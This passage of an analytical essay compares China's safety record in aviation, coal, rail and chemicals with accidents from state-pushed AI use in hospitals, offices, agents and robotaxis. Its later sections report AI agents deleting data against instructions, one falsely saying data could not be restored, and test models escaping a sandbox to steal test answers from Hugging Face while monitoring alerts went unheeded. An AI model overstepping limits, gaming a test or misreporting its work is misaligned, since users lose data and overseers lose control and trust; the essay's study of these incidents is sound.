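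The nuclear industry's version is the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), formed after Chernobyl. Its members inspect each other's plants and compare results in confidence. Ding says a badly run plant may refuse to share its data with the public but agree to share them only with other operators. He thinks private shaming works better than public shaming in these industries, although he says public transparency matters a great deal elsewhere.

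Aviation provides the best evidence that China's safety record is real. Chinese airlines had a series of deadly crashes in the early 1990s, but between August 2010 and March 2022 they made more than 30 million flights without a fatal passenger crash. At the worldwide rate for 2012 to 2016, they would have had about nine fatal crashes. Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, and so is censorship, because nobody can hide the loss of an airliner for long. It's harder to say how much the industry associations contributed. Chinese airlines were also buying new Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and both manufacturers had their own reasons to want them flown well.

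The absence of a meltdown in China is much weaker evidence, because its reactors have run for well under 1,000 reactor-years in total. If the true rate were one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, a worldwide estimate that Downer cites, there would be a 72% chance of seeing none even in 1,000 reactor-years. Any case for Chinese nuclear safety therefore has to rest on smaller incidents and operating data. Operators are willing to share much of this information with the associations because it is kept confidential, but Ding says this limited transparency makes the associations hard to research.

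Chemicals are a useful comparison because the same government's safety record there is much worse. An explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin killed 173 people in 2015, and another at a plant in Xiangshui killed 78 in 2019. The industry has a shared safety programme, Responsible Care, which spread internationally after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India. But Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that the toxic emissions of its American members improved more slowly than those of non-members. Their study measured emissions rather than accidents, but it suggests that an association that admits weak performers can shield them from scrutiny if it has no way to pressure them.

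### Punishing people who stay silent

Ding's evidence bears most directly on Drexel and Kelley's argument when it concerns reporting. American aviation protects pilots and technicians who report mistakes. Ding says one of the main obstacles to safer flying in China was that staff feared punishment if they reported a problem or a colleague's failure to follow procedure. China also ended up with rigorous reporting, and his early interviews suggest that officials achieved this by imposing heavier punishments for failing to report.

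Punishing concealment more heavily than reported incidents could work if hidden incidents are discovered often enough. If reporting an incident costs an employee a month's pay and being caught hiding it costs a year's pay, an employee who cares only about money will report it when the chance of discovery is above one in twelve. In aviation it often is, because an aircraft's recorders log a hard landing whether or not the pilot reports it. If inspectors discovered only one hidden incident in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed 100 months' pay to have the same effect.

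Punishing officials for accidents can lead them to misreport deaths. From 2004, China set each province ceilings for accidental deaths, and exceeding them could harm officials' chances of promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that reported deaths fell just below the ceiling far more often than just above it. Accurate counts would not cluster this way, so some officials were probably adjusting the numbers.

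Local officials sometimes helped mine owners hide accidents. In July 2008, an explosion at the Lijiawa coal mine in Hebei province killed 34 miners and a rescuer. The owners and local officials concealed it for 85 days, partly by paying journalists to keep quiet. This is the danger of suppressed information that Drexel and Kelley describe, since an inspector who doesn't know about the deaths can't close a neighboring mine for the same fault.

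Censoring news of accidents doesn't have to stop an industry from learning from them, however, since a regulator can keep a crash report from the public and still send its lessons to every airline. Three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022 with 132 people on board, China's aviation authority had still not published a final report. American officials reportedly suspected that someone in the cockpit had crashed the plane on purpose, in which case it wasn't an accident. Chinese airlines may know more about the crash than the public does, but outsiders can't check whether anyone learned from it.

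Chinese government agencies have publicly warned users about AI agents, so the government doesn't suppress all bad news about AI. But it is easier for officials to warn about a product in general than to admit that their own office has harmed somebody with it.

### Fewer deaths in coal mines

Tim Wright, a historian of the Chinese coal industry, has studied how its mines became less deadly. The official figures show an enormous improvement:

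| Year | Deaths in coal mines | Deaths per million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 6,995 | 4.94 |
| 2007 | 3,786 | 1.49 |
| 2012 | 1,384 | 0.37 |
| 2018 | 333 | 0.09 |

Output more than doubled over the same period, so this is a case in which the accident rate fell much faster than exposure grew.

Mining very likely became safer between 2002 and 2018, although Lijiawa and the death ceilings give reason to doubt the exact official figures. If the official death rate for 2002 was accurate, mine owners and officials would have had to hide 98 of every 100 deaths in 2018 for the true rate to have stayed the same. They probably hid some deaths in 2002 as well, in which case they would have had to hide an even larger share in 2018.

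Wright draws attention to the small mines run by townships and private owners, which multiplied after the economic reforms of the 1980s. In the mid-2000s, officials said small mines produced about a third of China's coal and accounted for two thirds of the deaths. By those figures, small mines had about four times as many deaths per tonne as larger mines. The government closed thousands of them and merged others into bigger companies.

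Closures can't explain the whole fall. On those proportions, moving all the small mines' output to larger ones would have halved the 2002 death rate, to about 2.5 deaths per million tonnes. The rate in 2018 was less than a twentieth of that. The remaining mines must also have become much safer, through some mixture of machinery, better gas control, stricter inspection and a workforce with other ways to earn a living.

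State pressure both worsened and improved safety in China's coal mines. China wanted as much coal as possible for its growing economy, and local governments had reasons to protect small mines that paid taxes and employed local people. The central government later used its authority to shut many of these mines. A government that can drive reckless expansion can also reverse it, but in China tens of thousands of miners died first.

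### The Wenzhou rail crash

High-speed rail is the closest of these cases to AI Plus, because it was a national campaign to spread an advanced technology quickly. One high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou on 23 July 2011. The official toll was 40 dead and 172 injured.

According to Railway Gazette's account of the collision, a fuse failed in an LKD2-T1 signalling unit during a thunderstorm. This left a signal green when it should have been red, and apparently stopped the equipment from detecting trains on that stretch of track. Staff knew that three other signals had failed but missed this one. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains, told the driver of train D3115 to proceed slowly. The faulty signalling stopped the train, and the driver couldn't reach the dispatcher by radio. The train stood there for more than seven minutes while the control centre's display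 showed the track as empty, and the dispatcher sent train D301 down the same line. D3115 reappeared on the display when it moved forward, less than a minute before the collision.

This was tight coupling in Perrow's terms, because people had under a minute to notice and act once the false signal had let the second train through. Signalling equipment should also fail safely, by showing red when it breaks down, but the LKD2-T1 showed green.

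The reasons lay in how the equipment was developed and approved. Han (2012) reports that the institute responsible for the LKD2-T1 never set up a formal development team for it or tested it thoroughly. The main signalling contractor, the institute's parent company, did not oversee the work properly. The railway ministry then allowed the system into service before it had been sufficiently tested. Investigators blamed 54 officials, and Beijing Review (2011) names the former railway minister, Liu Zhijun, among the three held mainly responsible. He had lost his post over corruption charges before the crash.

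The handling of the aftermath supports Drexel and Kelley. Workers buried part of the wreckage at the site within a day, which caused such anger that they dug it up again. According to SHINE's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash*, the official report itself criticised the ministry for not issuing information in time. Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011) reports that the government missed its deadline for publishing the findings and offered little explanation, and that even state media complained. Zhang (2019) argues in *工程传播视野中的重大工程事故及其应急管理* that the confused flow of information after the crash fed rumours and hampered both the rescue and the investigation. He recommends an open, anonymous system for reporting accidents, which would be closer to the American approach than to punishing silence.

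The government did slow its high-speed rail programme after the Wenzhou crash. On 10 August 2011 it ordered safety checks on every high-speed line and cut top speeds from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour on the fastest lines and from 250 to 200 on the next fastest. Ni's *After Wenzhou Train Wreck, China to Implement Universal Slowdown* reports that officials would also reassess approved projects that had not yet broken ground, and would probably approve no new ones for the time being. The new railway minister had wanted lower speeds since February, so the crash may have settled an existing debate in his favour.

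Yang and Cao (2012), in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*, write that the government admitted expanding the network too quickly but kept the plan. They also note that the railway ministry was deep in debt, so some of the slowdown in construction had little to do with safety. By 2019 China had more than 25,000 kilometres of high-speed line in operation, according to the World Bank (2019), about three times the length Ni gives for 2011. No comparable collision happened on the network in the decade after Wenzhou.

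Even with the crash, the trains were fairly safe. Facts and Details' *Train Accidents and Safety in China* quotes a World Bank specialist who estimated in 2013 that the network carried at least 400 million people a year and that 40 had died in four years. That is about one death per 40 million journeys. Like Concorde's record, the figure depends on a single accident. The evidence of careless testing is more informative because other stations used the same type of equipment. The ministry said it had rechecked every unit of that type, but Railway Gazette notes that the official report does not state whether investigators found similar problems elsewhere.

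### The state, income or the industry

China's airlines had a good safety record in the same years, and under the same leadership, in which its chemical plants exploded. State direction is therefore not enough by itself to make a technology dangerous. National income cannot explain the difference either, since both industries belonged to the same economy.

Income is a better explanation for changes over time. In 1907, 3,242 people died in American coal mines, or about 7.4 for every million tonnes produced. That rate was 50% higher than China's official rate in 2002, even though the United States had elections and a free press. The Bhopal disaster also happened in a democracy, at a plant owned by the Indian subsidiary of an American company. As countries grow richer, firms can afford better equipment and workers can turn down the most dangerous jobs. Rising incomes eventually helped to make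 roads safer in a similar way.

But income alone can't explain death rates in coal mining. India was poorer than China in 2005 and had roughly a tenth of its deaths per tonne of coal. India dug most of its coal from open pits, while most Chinese coal came from underground, where gas and collapsing roofs kill far more people, so the gap can't simply be credited to Indian democracy. A fair test of political systems would compare countries with similar incomes and similar mines, and there are too few of those to support firm conclusions.

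Industry structure best fits the differences in safety between Chinese industries. A few dozen airlines and a handful of nuclear operators are easy to monitor, have large sums at stake and deal with foreign regulators or peers. The worst coal mines and chemical plants were numerous, often small, and could disappear after an accident. High-speed rail was an exception, because it involved very few organisations but still skipped testing. The railway ministry both ran the trains and supervised their safety, and its leaders' careers depended on building quickly. China abolished the ministry in 2013 and separated the regulator from the operator.

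The state still matters in this account, because it decides how many firms an industry has, who inspects them, and what officials gain by moving quickly. Drexel and Kelley are probably right that censorship and political haste make accidents worse when they occur. Their broader claim that China is the most dangerous place for a new technology has much weaker support.

### Whether AI has a reputation collective

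Ding and Li's explanation would be encouraging for AI safety if AI developers shared a reputation as airlines do. They may to some extent, since a serious accident could lead voters to distrust all AI and governments to regulate every developer. Under the White House Accord, six companies have already accepted common commitments after safety failures that not all of them had caused. But customers can often switch models in an afternoon, and if a hospital replaces a faulty model with a rival's, the rival gains from the accident.

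National rivalry weakens the shared interest further. An airliner crash in China was also a problem for the plane's foreign maker, Boeing or Airbus. If a Chinese model failed badly, American developers might cite the failure as a reason to buy American models, and the CNAS proposal to outcompete China would look more attractive. Chinese developers could likewise use an American accident to promote their own models.

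No AI association yet does what WANO does. Leading American developers share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, but it admits only firms that build the most capable models and can show a commitment to safety. WANO is valuable largely because it includes operators that others worry about. China's new AI safety association resembles a government safety institute more than a club of competing firms that inspect each other. Ding also points out that new safety institutions in other industries have usually followed accidents with severe loss of life. The AI field has not agreed on what kind of deadly accident to prepare for.

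Even a good association of developers would leave out most of the places where AI is used. A county tax office loses nothing when another county's model wrongly bills someone, and few people would connect the two offices. Billing mistakes are also easier to hide than a crash, so punishing offices for not reporting them would work badly. Peer inspection would be a huge task. WANO aims to review each nuclear station about every four years. Reviewing 10,000 public offices that often would take 2,500 reviews a year, or ten every working day.

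In these respects, the offices and clinics that AI Plus is meant to reach are more like small coal mines than airlines, although a typical mistake in them will do far less harm than a mine explosion. An office with a ready-made machine that nobody there understands is also somewhat like a township mine that had no engineer. China made coal safer partly by closing thousands of its weakest sites, whereas a diffusion strategy succeeds only by bringing in offices that would otherwise have waited to adopt AI.

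## What has been observed where governments push AI into use

Some of the clinics and local offices that China wants to bring into its AI campaign have had AI for more than a year. Researchers have examined what hospitals disclosed about their AI, and journalists have reported on the everyday use of AI agents, government chatbots and driverless taxis. These records are good evidence of how quickly AI spread and how well people checked it, but much weaker evidence of how many people it harmed.

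### DeepSeek in China's leading hospitals

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that hospitals could run on their own servers. Three weeks later, on 10 February, the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University announced that it was using DeepSeek. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found 37 deployments within a month of that first one, and 58, in 48 hospitals, by late June.

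The hospitals wanted more than help with paperwork. They intended 35 of the deployments to help doctors make diagnoses and 23 to recommend treatments or drugs, while 29 covered clinical notes and 28 covered appointments. Few hospitals said how they had checked the model first:

| What the hospital disclosed | Deployments, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| That it had tested the model beforehand | 21 |
| Results of the tests | 13 |
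| Possible risks and countermeasures | 5 |
| Test cases and methods | 0 |

Outside researchers could not make up for this in time. Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies that tested DeepSeek on clinical cases, but only two came out before April and 20 came out after May. None tested a version installed at one of these hospitals. The typical study used just 21 cases. A model that got 19 right would score 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%.

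The hospitals also reported that DeepSeek's diagnoses were 90% to 100% accurate, while studies that compared its answers with a known correct diagnosis found 62% to 89%. Both sets of figures could be right if the hospitals had tuned the model to their own work or tested it on easier cases. Jiang and colleagues suspect that some hospitals publicised their successes selectively, because they were competing to adopt DeepSeek and didn't want to seem backward.

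The review counts missing safeguards but does not count injured patients. Some hospitals may have tested the model without saying so, although the reviewers doubt that most had time to do it thoroughly. Deployment also does not show that doctors used the model much, and an untested model does no harm if nobody uses it. Vendors quoted in ChinAI said their machines might not serve enough simultaneous users in a large hospital, and that outdated computer systems were an obstacle in small ones. They also said that hospital leaders asked no questions after some demonstrations.

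At least some hospitals now use AI heavily. According to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026), West China Hospital in Chengdu says its documentation agent wrote more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes a record. If one record in 1,000 contained a serious mistake that the doctor missed, there would have been about 1,100 such mistakes at one hospital that year. Finding the actual rate would require comparing a sample of the records with what patients and doctors said.

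### "Too fast, too soon"

Researchers in China warned in the medical journal JAMA in 2025 that hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". Shen's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* reports that at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek's models for diagnosis and decision support by early March. The researchers feared that some doctors would trust plausible but false answers, and that more careful doctors would lose time checking answers in urgent cases.

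The JAMA group also said that hospitals running the model locally each have to protect their own system, and that many were not equipped to do so. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, however, treats local use as an advantage because patients' data can stay inside the hospital.

One of the group, the ophthalmologist Wong Tien-yin, told The Wire China that his greatest worry was that a tragic accident would destroy trust in medical language models and delay their use by years. If he is right, an accident at one hospital could damage trust in the others, as happens with nuclear operators, but hospitals have nothing like the nuclear industry's system for learning from each other. A consultant quoted in the same article said Chinese hospitals had never made a practice of sharing data.

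Public records show almost no harm to patients so far. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, counted more than 830 hospitals with DeepSeek by June 2025 but found no liability case over medical AI software in China's public database of court judgments. A widely shared report of a lawsuit in Beijing, which gave a date, a court and a claim for 3 million yuan, was invented.

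Finding no relevant cases in a court database is weak evidence of safety. Chinese rules treat AI as an aid and leave the final diagnosis to the doctor, so if a doctor using AI misdiagnosed a patient, the patient would probably sue the hospital for ordinary negligence. The patient might never learn that the doctor had used AI. Cases also take time to reach a judgment, and the paper appeared only nine months after the first deployments.

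The effect of medical AI also depends on the care patients would get without it. The Wire China cites a 2020 study in which as few as a fifth of village clinicians correctly diagnosed unstable angina, a common heart condition. In another study, Baidu's Ernie Bot was right 77% of the time on angina and asthma, compared with 25% for doctors in the small city of Luohe. But it ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed unsuitable drugs at high rates. A health ministry that counted only missed diagnoses would see a large improvement but miss the overtreatment.

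### How far the state pushed, and how regulators replied

In November 2024, China's National Health Commission published a list of 84 possible uses of AI, as a reference. Wang and Zhou found no basis for a claim that the commission had required all of the country's top-tier hospitals to adopt AI by 2025. In the first wave of deployments, hospital managers seem to have responded to a general signal, as local officials did after the national AI plan of 2017.

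The push became more explicit in November 2025, when the commission and four other agencies set goals for the whole health system. They want AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment to be nearly universal in community and village clinics by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). The policy also has a section on safety, which CCTV News' *Five Authorities Issue Opinions on Promoting and Regulating the Application* (2025) summarises as better reviews, new methods of supervision and early warning, and stronger data protection. It's unclear whether the JAMA article influenced it.

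Some of the rules are more specific. In February 2025, as the first hospitals installed DeepSeek, the medical insurance bureau in Hunan province banned prescriptions generated automatically by AI. In August 2026 a national ethics committee issued guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports that they forbid using AI output as a final diagnosis and exaggerating a model's performance. The rule against exaggeration would be relevant to the hospitals that advertised near-perfect accuracy, but it covers imaging, not language models that write notes and suggest treatments.

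Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a centre under the industry ministry only began recruiting partners in July 2026 to build a standard test for language models, covering 31 risks. That was 17 months after the first of the top hospitals announced its deployment. Regulators responded to the rollout, but by then hospitals had begun relying on their own judgement.

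### OpenClaw

China's local and central governments took opposite approaches to OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a user's files, email and other programs so that the model can act as an agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. By March 2026 it was a craze in China, and *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 people queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it on their laptops.

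Several local governments offered money. Shenzhen's Longgang district promised up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to one-person companies, and Wuxi promised up to 5 million yuan for advances in robotics and industrial uses. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that a high-tech zone in Hefei offered OpenClaw projects up to 10 million yuan in vouchers for computing power, and that Longgang offered a separate subsidy of up to 4 million yuan for demonstration projects.

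On 10 March the national computer emergency response team warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were weak, so an attacker who got in could easily take over the whole system. It also said the agent could misunderstand its user and delete important emails. By the next day, government agencies and state firms had reportedly told staff not to install it on work devices. heise's *AI bot hype in China* says that some employees had to report any use to a supervisor, and that a few restrictions may have covered the families of military personnel. The government did not impose a general ban.

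A centre under the Ministry of Public Security issued a second warning on 13 March. Zhao (2026) reports in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* that outsiders could reach more than 200,000 active OpenClaw systems over the internet, about 23,000 of them in China. The centre said that remote access required no login and that agents sometimes ignored their instructions.

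These figures don't suggest that China's subsidies produced an unusual number of unsafe installations. China had about 11% of the exposed systems but about 17% of the world's people. The other 177,000 or so systems were in countries where OpenClaw mostly spread without government support. But the count came only days after many of the subsidy offers, and it leaves out computers that outsiders could not reach, where an agent could still delete its owner's files.

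The harm reported in China was modest. A thief nearly maxed out one man's credit card after the man exposed his browser to the internet while using OpenClaw. The OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026) lists users whose agents kept running and ran up unexpectedly large bills, and a student whose AI-written paper contained invented references. The bills are the clearest accident. The card fraud was deliberate, though the man's carelessness made it possible, and the student meant to deceive even if the false references were a surprise.

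The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* reports that attackers elsewhere broke into exposed systems in several countries. Gordon mentions agents that deleted emails and code libraries. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described running to her computer to stop OpenClaw from deleting her inbox, though she had told it to ask before acting. Her knowledge of how agents go wrong didn't protect her, so a short training course probably wouldn't protect office workers. Limiting what an agent can delete would be more reliable.

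### Agents that deleted company data

Agents have caused similar accidents in companies that no government had told to adopt AI. In July 2025 a coding agent from the American company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the agent, had told it to make no more changes. After the deletion, it wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

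The Financial Times reported that in December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem, and Kiro's solution was to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. One of Amazon's cloud services was down for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access rights, not the AI. Both explanations can be true, because a poor decision by an agent does more damage when the agent has more access.

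These accidents had much the same cause as the deleted emails. Someone gave an agent the power to take irreversible actions and relied on it to follow instructions. Whether the data was backed up mattered much more than whether the agent was subsidized, and a large software company is more likely to have a backup than a village clinic or a one-person company in Longgang.

Market-led adoption isn't always voluntary for workers, either. The Financial Times also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did. Such a target can put the same pressure on staff as one set by a ministry. The main difference is that a company usually bears more of the harm when it loses its own database, while a public office can pass much of the harm from its mistakes on to citizens.

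### Language models in government offices

China's government has recognised the danger of adopting AI for show. In October 2025, soon after AI Plus, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the planning commission published *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The guidelines suggest 13 uses in government, from answering the public's questions to predicting natural disasters. They also tell officials to avoid "digital formalism", which includes redundant systems, the blind pursuit of technological leadership and forced use.

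Under the guidelines, models may only assist staff. Offices should test a model before launch, label its output and warn users of its limits. Where a model serves the public, offices should guard against hallucinations with measures such as human review, real-time controls or checks by several models. This advice is sensible, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so human review is probably more useful than a second model. The guidelines are presented as a basic reference, and their effect depends largely on whether officials follow them while also trying to meet adoption targets.

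The guidelines also favour centralisation. Provinces may run shared models, and county governments should in principle use the same models as the level above them. China has roughly 2,800 county-level governments in 31 mainland provinces and equivalent regions, so a provincial model could serve about 90 counties. Sharing a model allows better testing, but the guidelines call for regular updates, and a bad update could affect all of those counties at once.

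The guidelines suggest that governments pay suppliers according to use, which could help to measure exposure. The invoices would show how often each office used its model, which a penetration rate does not. If offices also recorded the errors they found, a province could calculate an accident rate.

Other countries show what kinds of errors to expect. From 2013 to 2015, the US state of Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud and demand repayment with heavy penalties. The state reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In some cases, MiDAS had spread a person's earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme spread them over a year. MiDAS mostly followed fixed rules, so an AI system that learns from data might have made different errors, but the lack of human review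 would have been just as harmful.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learning system to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error, and one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked high-scoring families weren't told why the system had selected those families. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned in January 2021. The model wasn't the main cause of the scandal. Officials also demanded the full benefit back over small mistakes, which left unfairly selected families with ruinous debts.

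Language models used by governments have also produced false information. In 2025 West Midlands Police in England helped keep fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a football match in Birmingham. The force's intelligence report cited an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable first blamed a Google search, then admitted in January 2026 that the false match came from Microsoft's Copilot. In 2024 a New York City chatbot for business owners told them that they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal, and the city kept the chatbot online.

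Outsiders did much to expose these errors. Claimants sued in Michigan, members of parliament questioned the Dutch and British officials, and journalists at The Markup tested the New York chatbot. Chinese citizens and reporters have fewer ways to expose such errors, so similar ones in Chinese government offices would be less likely to become public. The shortage of documented Chinese cases is therefore weak evidence that these offices make fewer errors.

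### Stalled taxis in Wuhan

Some AI failures are too visible to hide. Shortly before 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police said nobody was hurt, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stationary taxis.

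This was a correlated failure. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Apollo Go had over 1,000 vehicles in Wuhan, so up to a tenth of them stopped. If each of 1,000 cars independently had a one-in-500 chance of breaking down on a given evening, about two would stop, not a hundred.

ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. That is a reasonable rule for one confused car on a quiet street, but it creates a new danger when dozens of cars follow it on a fast road. At Wenzhou, the signalling equipment should have stopped the trains when it failed. In Wuhan, stopping was the problem. The account of the cause may be incomplete, because Baidu had still not published the details by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

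ifeng reports that the emergency button and back-seat phone were also of no real use to some passengers, and that police had to rescue people from an elevated road. A support centre with enough staff for two breakdowns an evening can't deal with a hundred. A provincial help desk would have the same problem if the model used by 90 counties failed.

Baidu and the government were able to stop the service quickly. Apollo Go suspended all rides in Wuhan the next day, and a few weeks later Beijing halted new permits for driverless vehicles. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that permits resumed in July. In August some Wuhan residents could book rides again, mostly in outlying districts with simpler traffic. By then officials had drafted a mandatory national standard requiring cars to handle a lost connection without remote help. If that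 standard becomes law, other companies will have to learn from Baidu's failure even though the public doesn't know exactly what went wrong.

Robotaxis in the United States, where private companies have led deployment, have had similar problems. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones. The regulator called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo then halted freeway rides throughout the United States, according to *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (CNA, 2026).

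Waymo's cars entered construction zones at different times and places, but they probably shared a weakness, as copies of the same model do. The Waymo and Wuhan fleets were both open to correlated failure because the cars in each shared software and reacted to the same events. The two countries differed in how the public was informed after the failures. California's regulator told the public why it had acted, whereas the people of Wuhan have had to rely on press accounts.

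Ordinary safety statistics can miss this kind of failure. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports that Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go was about ten times as safe as human drivers. FintecDaily puts the service's total distance with no one at the wheel at over 240 million kilometres. That is enough to compare rates of minor crashes, if everyone defines them the same way, but too little to establish whether the robotaxis cause fewer deaths. The United States has about one road death per 134 million kilometres driven, so robotaxis with the same death rate would have about a 17% chance of causing no deaths over 240 million kilometres. A taxi that stops on an expressway without hitting anything may also not be counted as a crash, even if it blocks an ambulance.

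### Why incident databases can't settle the comparison

Two public collections could supply the numbers to compare AI accidents in countries that push deployment with those in other countries. The AI Incident Database gives each event a number, and its *Entity* page for Baidu lists the Wuhan stoppage as incident 1460, so the collection had reached roughly that size by spring 2026. Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on this database, counted 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the other collection, a monitor that uses software to find and classify news reports.

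The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident records both depend heavily on the press. The database's entry on Wuhan rests on three reports. The OECD's entry on OpenClaw in China combines five articles, of which its software classed two as describing actual harm, two as describing possible harm and one as background. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on an OECD study of such reports and treats them as an early warning, not a complete measure of harm. Journalists are much more likely to hear about a hundred taxis blocking a road than about a hundred medical records with the wrong dose.

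The databases also count each event once, however many people it affected. The incident involving a hundred taxis in Wuhan counts the same as a Baidu taxi's alleged collision with a single pedestrian. The false matches and stolen card numbers of the past two years would be listed alongside real accidents, so anyone comparing accident rates would first have to separate accidents from misuse.

A bigger problem is the lack of figures on how much AI is used. Recorded incidents rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. But OpenAI reported 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. If other AI use grew at a similar pace, the number of incidents per use probably fell, unless journalists also became less likely to report them.

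The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × accident rate × share of accidents recorded

Suppose country A pushes AI into every office and controls its press, while country B has less use and more open reporting:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI a year | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Accident rate | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200,000 |
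| Accidents | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 50 |

Country B has two and a half times as many recorded incidents as Country A but half as many actual accidents. Correcting only for censorship would suggest that AI is more dangerous to use in A, although each use there is five times safer. The recorded counts alone, 20 in A and 50 in B, are not enough to work out any of the other figures.

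Censorship hides some accidents more than others. Chinese officials could hardly deny that robotaxis had blocked the roads of a large city, and police issued a statement within hours. But a clinic can conceal a misdiagnosis, and an editor who hears of one may decide not to publish it. Accident counts for China are therefore likely to be most complete for robotaxis and least complete for hospitals and government offices, where the state is pushing AI hardest.

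A country could get better figures without waiting for press reports by requiring hospitals and offices to report how often they use a model, and having independent reviewers check a random sample of cases. If a province reviewed 10,000 AI-assisted decisions and found 20 serious errors, the true rate would probably be between about one in 800 and one in 320. The province could then review the same number of decisions made without AI for comparison. A government that censored the results would still learn from them, but outsiders could not compare its record with anyone else's.

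## Incidents at frontier developers and expert estimates of catastrophe

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible, so records of deployed AI would not have revealed the danger. Both companies published accounts of the incident, and two other developers then disclosed similar accidents. These cases are the best direct evidence of what goes wrong when companies build the strongest models. Only expert judgement is available on the largest accidents that people fear.

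### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws without help. To measure their full ability, it made the models less likely to refuse and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI intended the test environment to have no open internet connection. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its database.

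One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. The other, a more capable research prototype, did most of the damage, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The break-in was an accident, since no person wanted it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that a model developed malicious goals. The agent seems to have been careful. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agent had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation.

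OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 9–13 July | The models attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff begin to see signs that an agent has escaped |
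| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained it before OpenAI made contact. OpenAI said in its statement that its security team discovered the activity internally. Both accounts can be true, but OpenAI discovered the activity nine days after the attack began and about seven weeks after the first warning.

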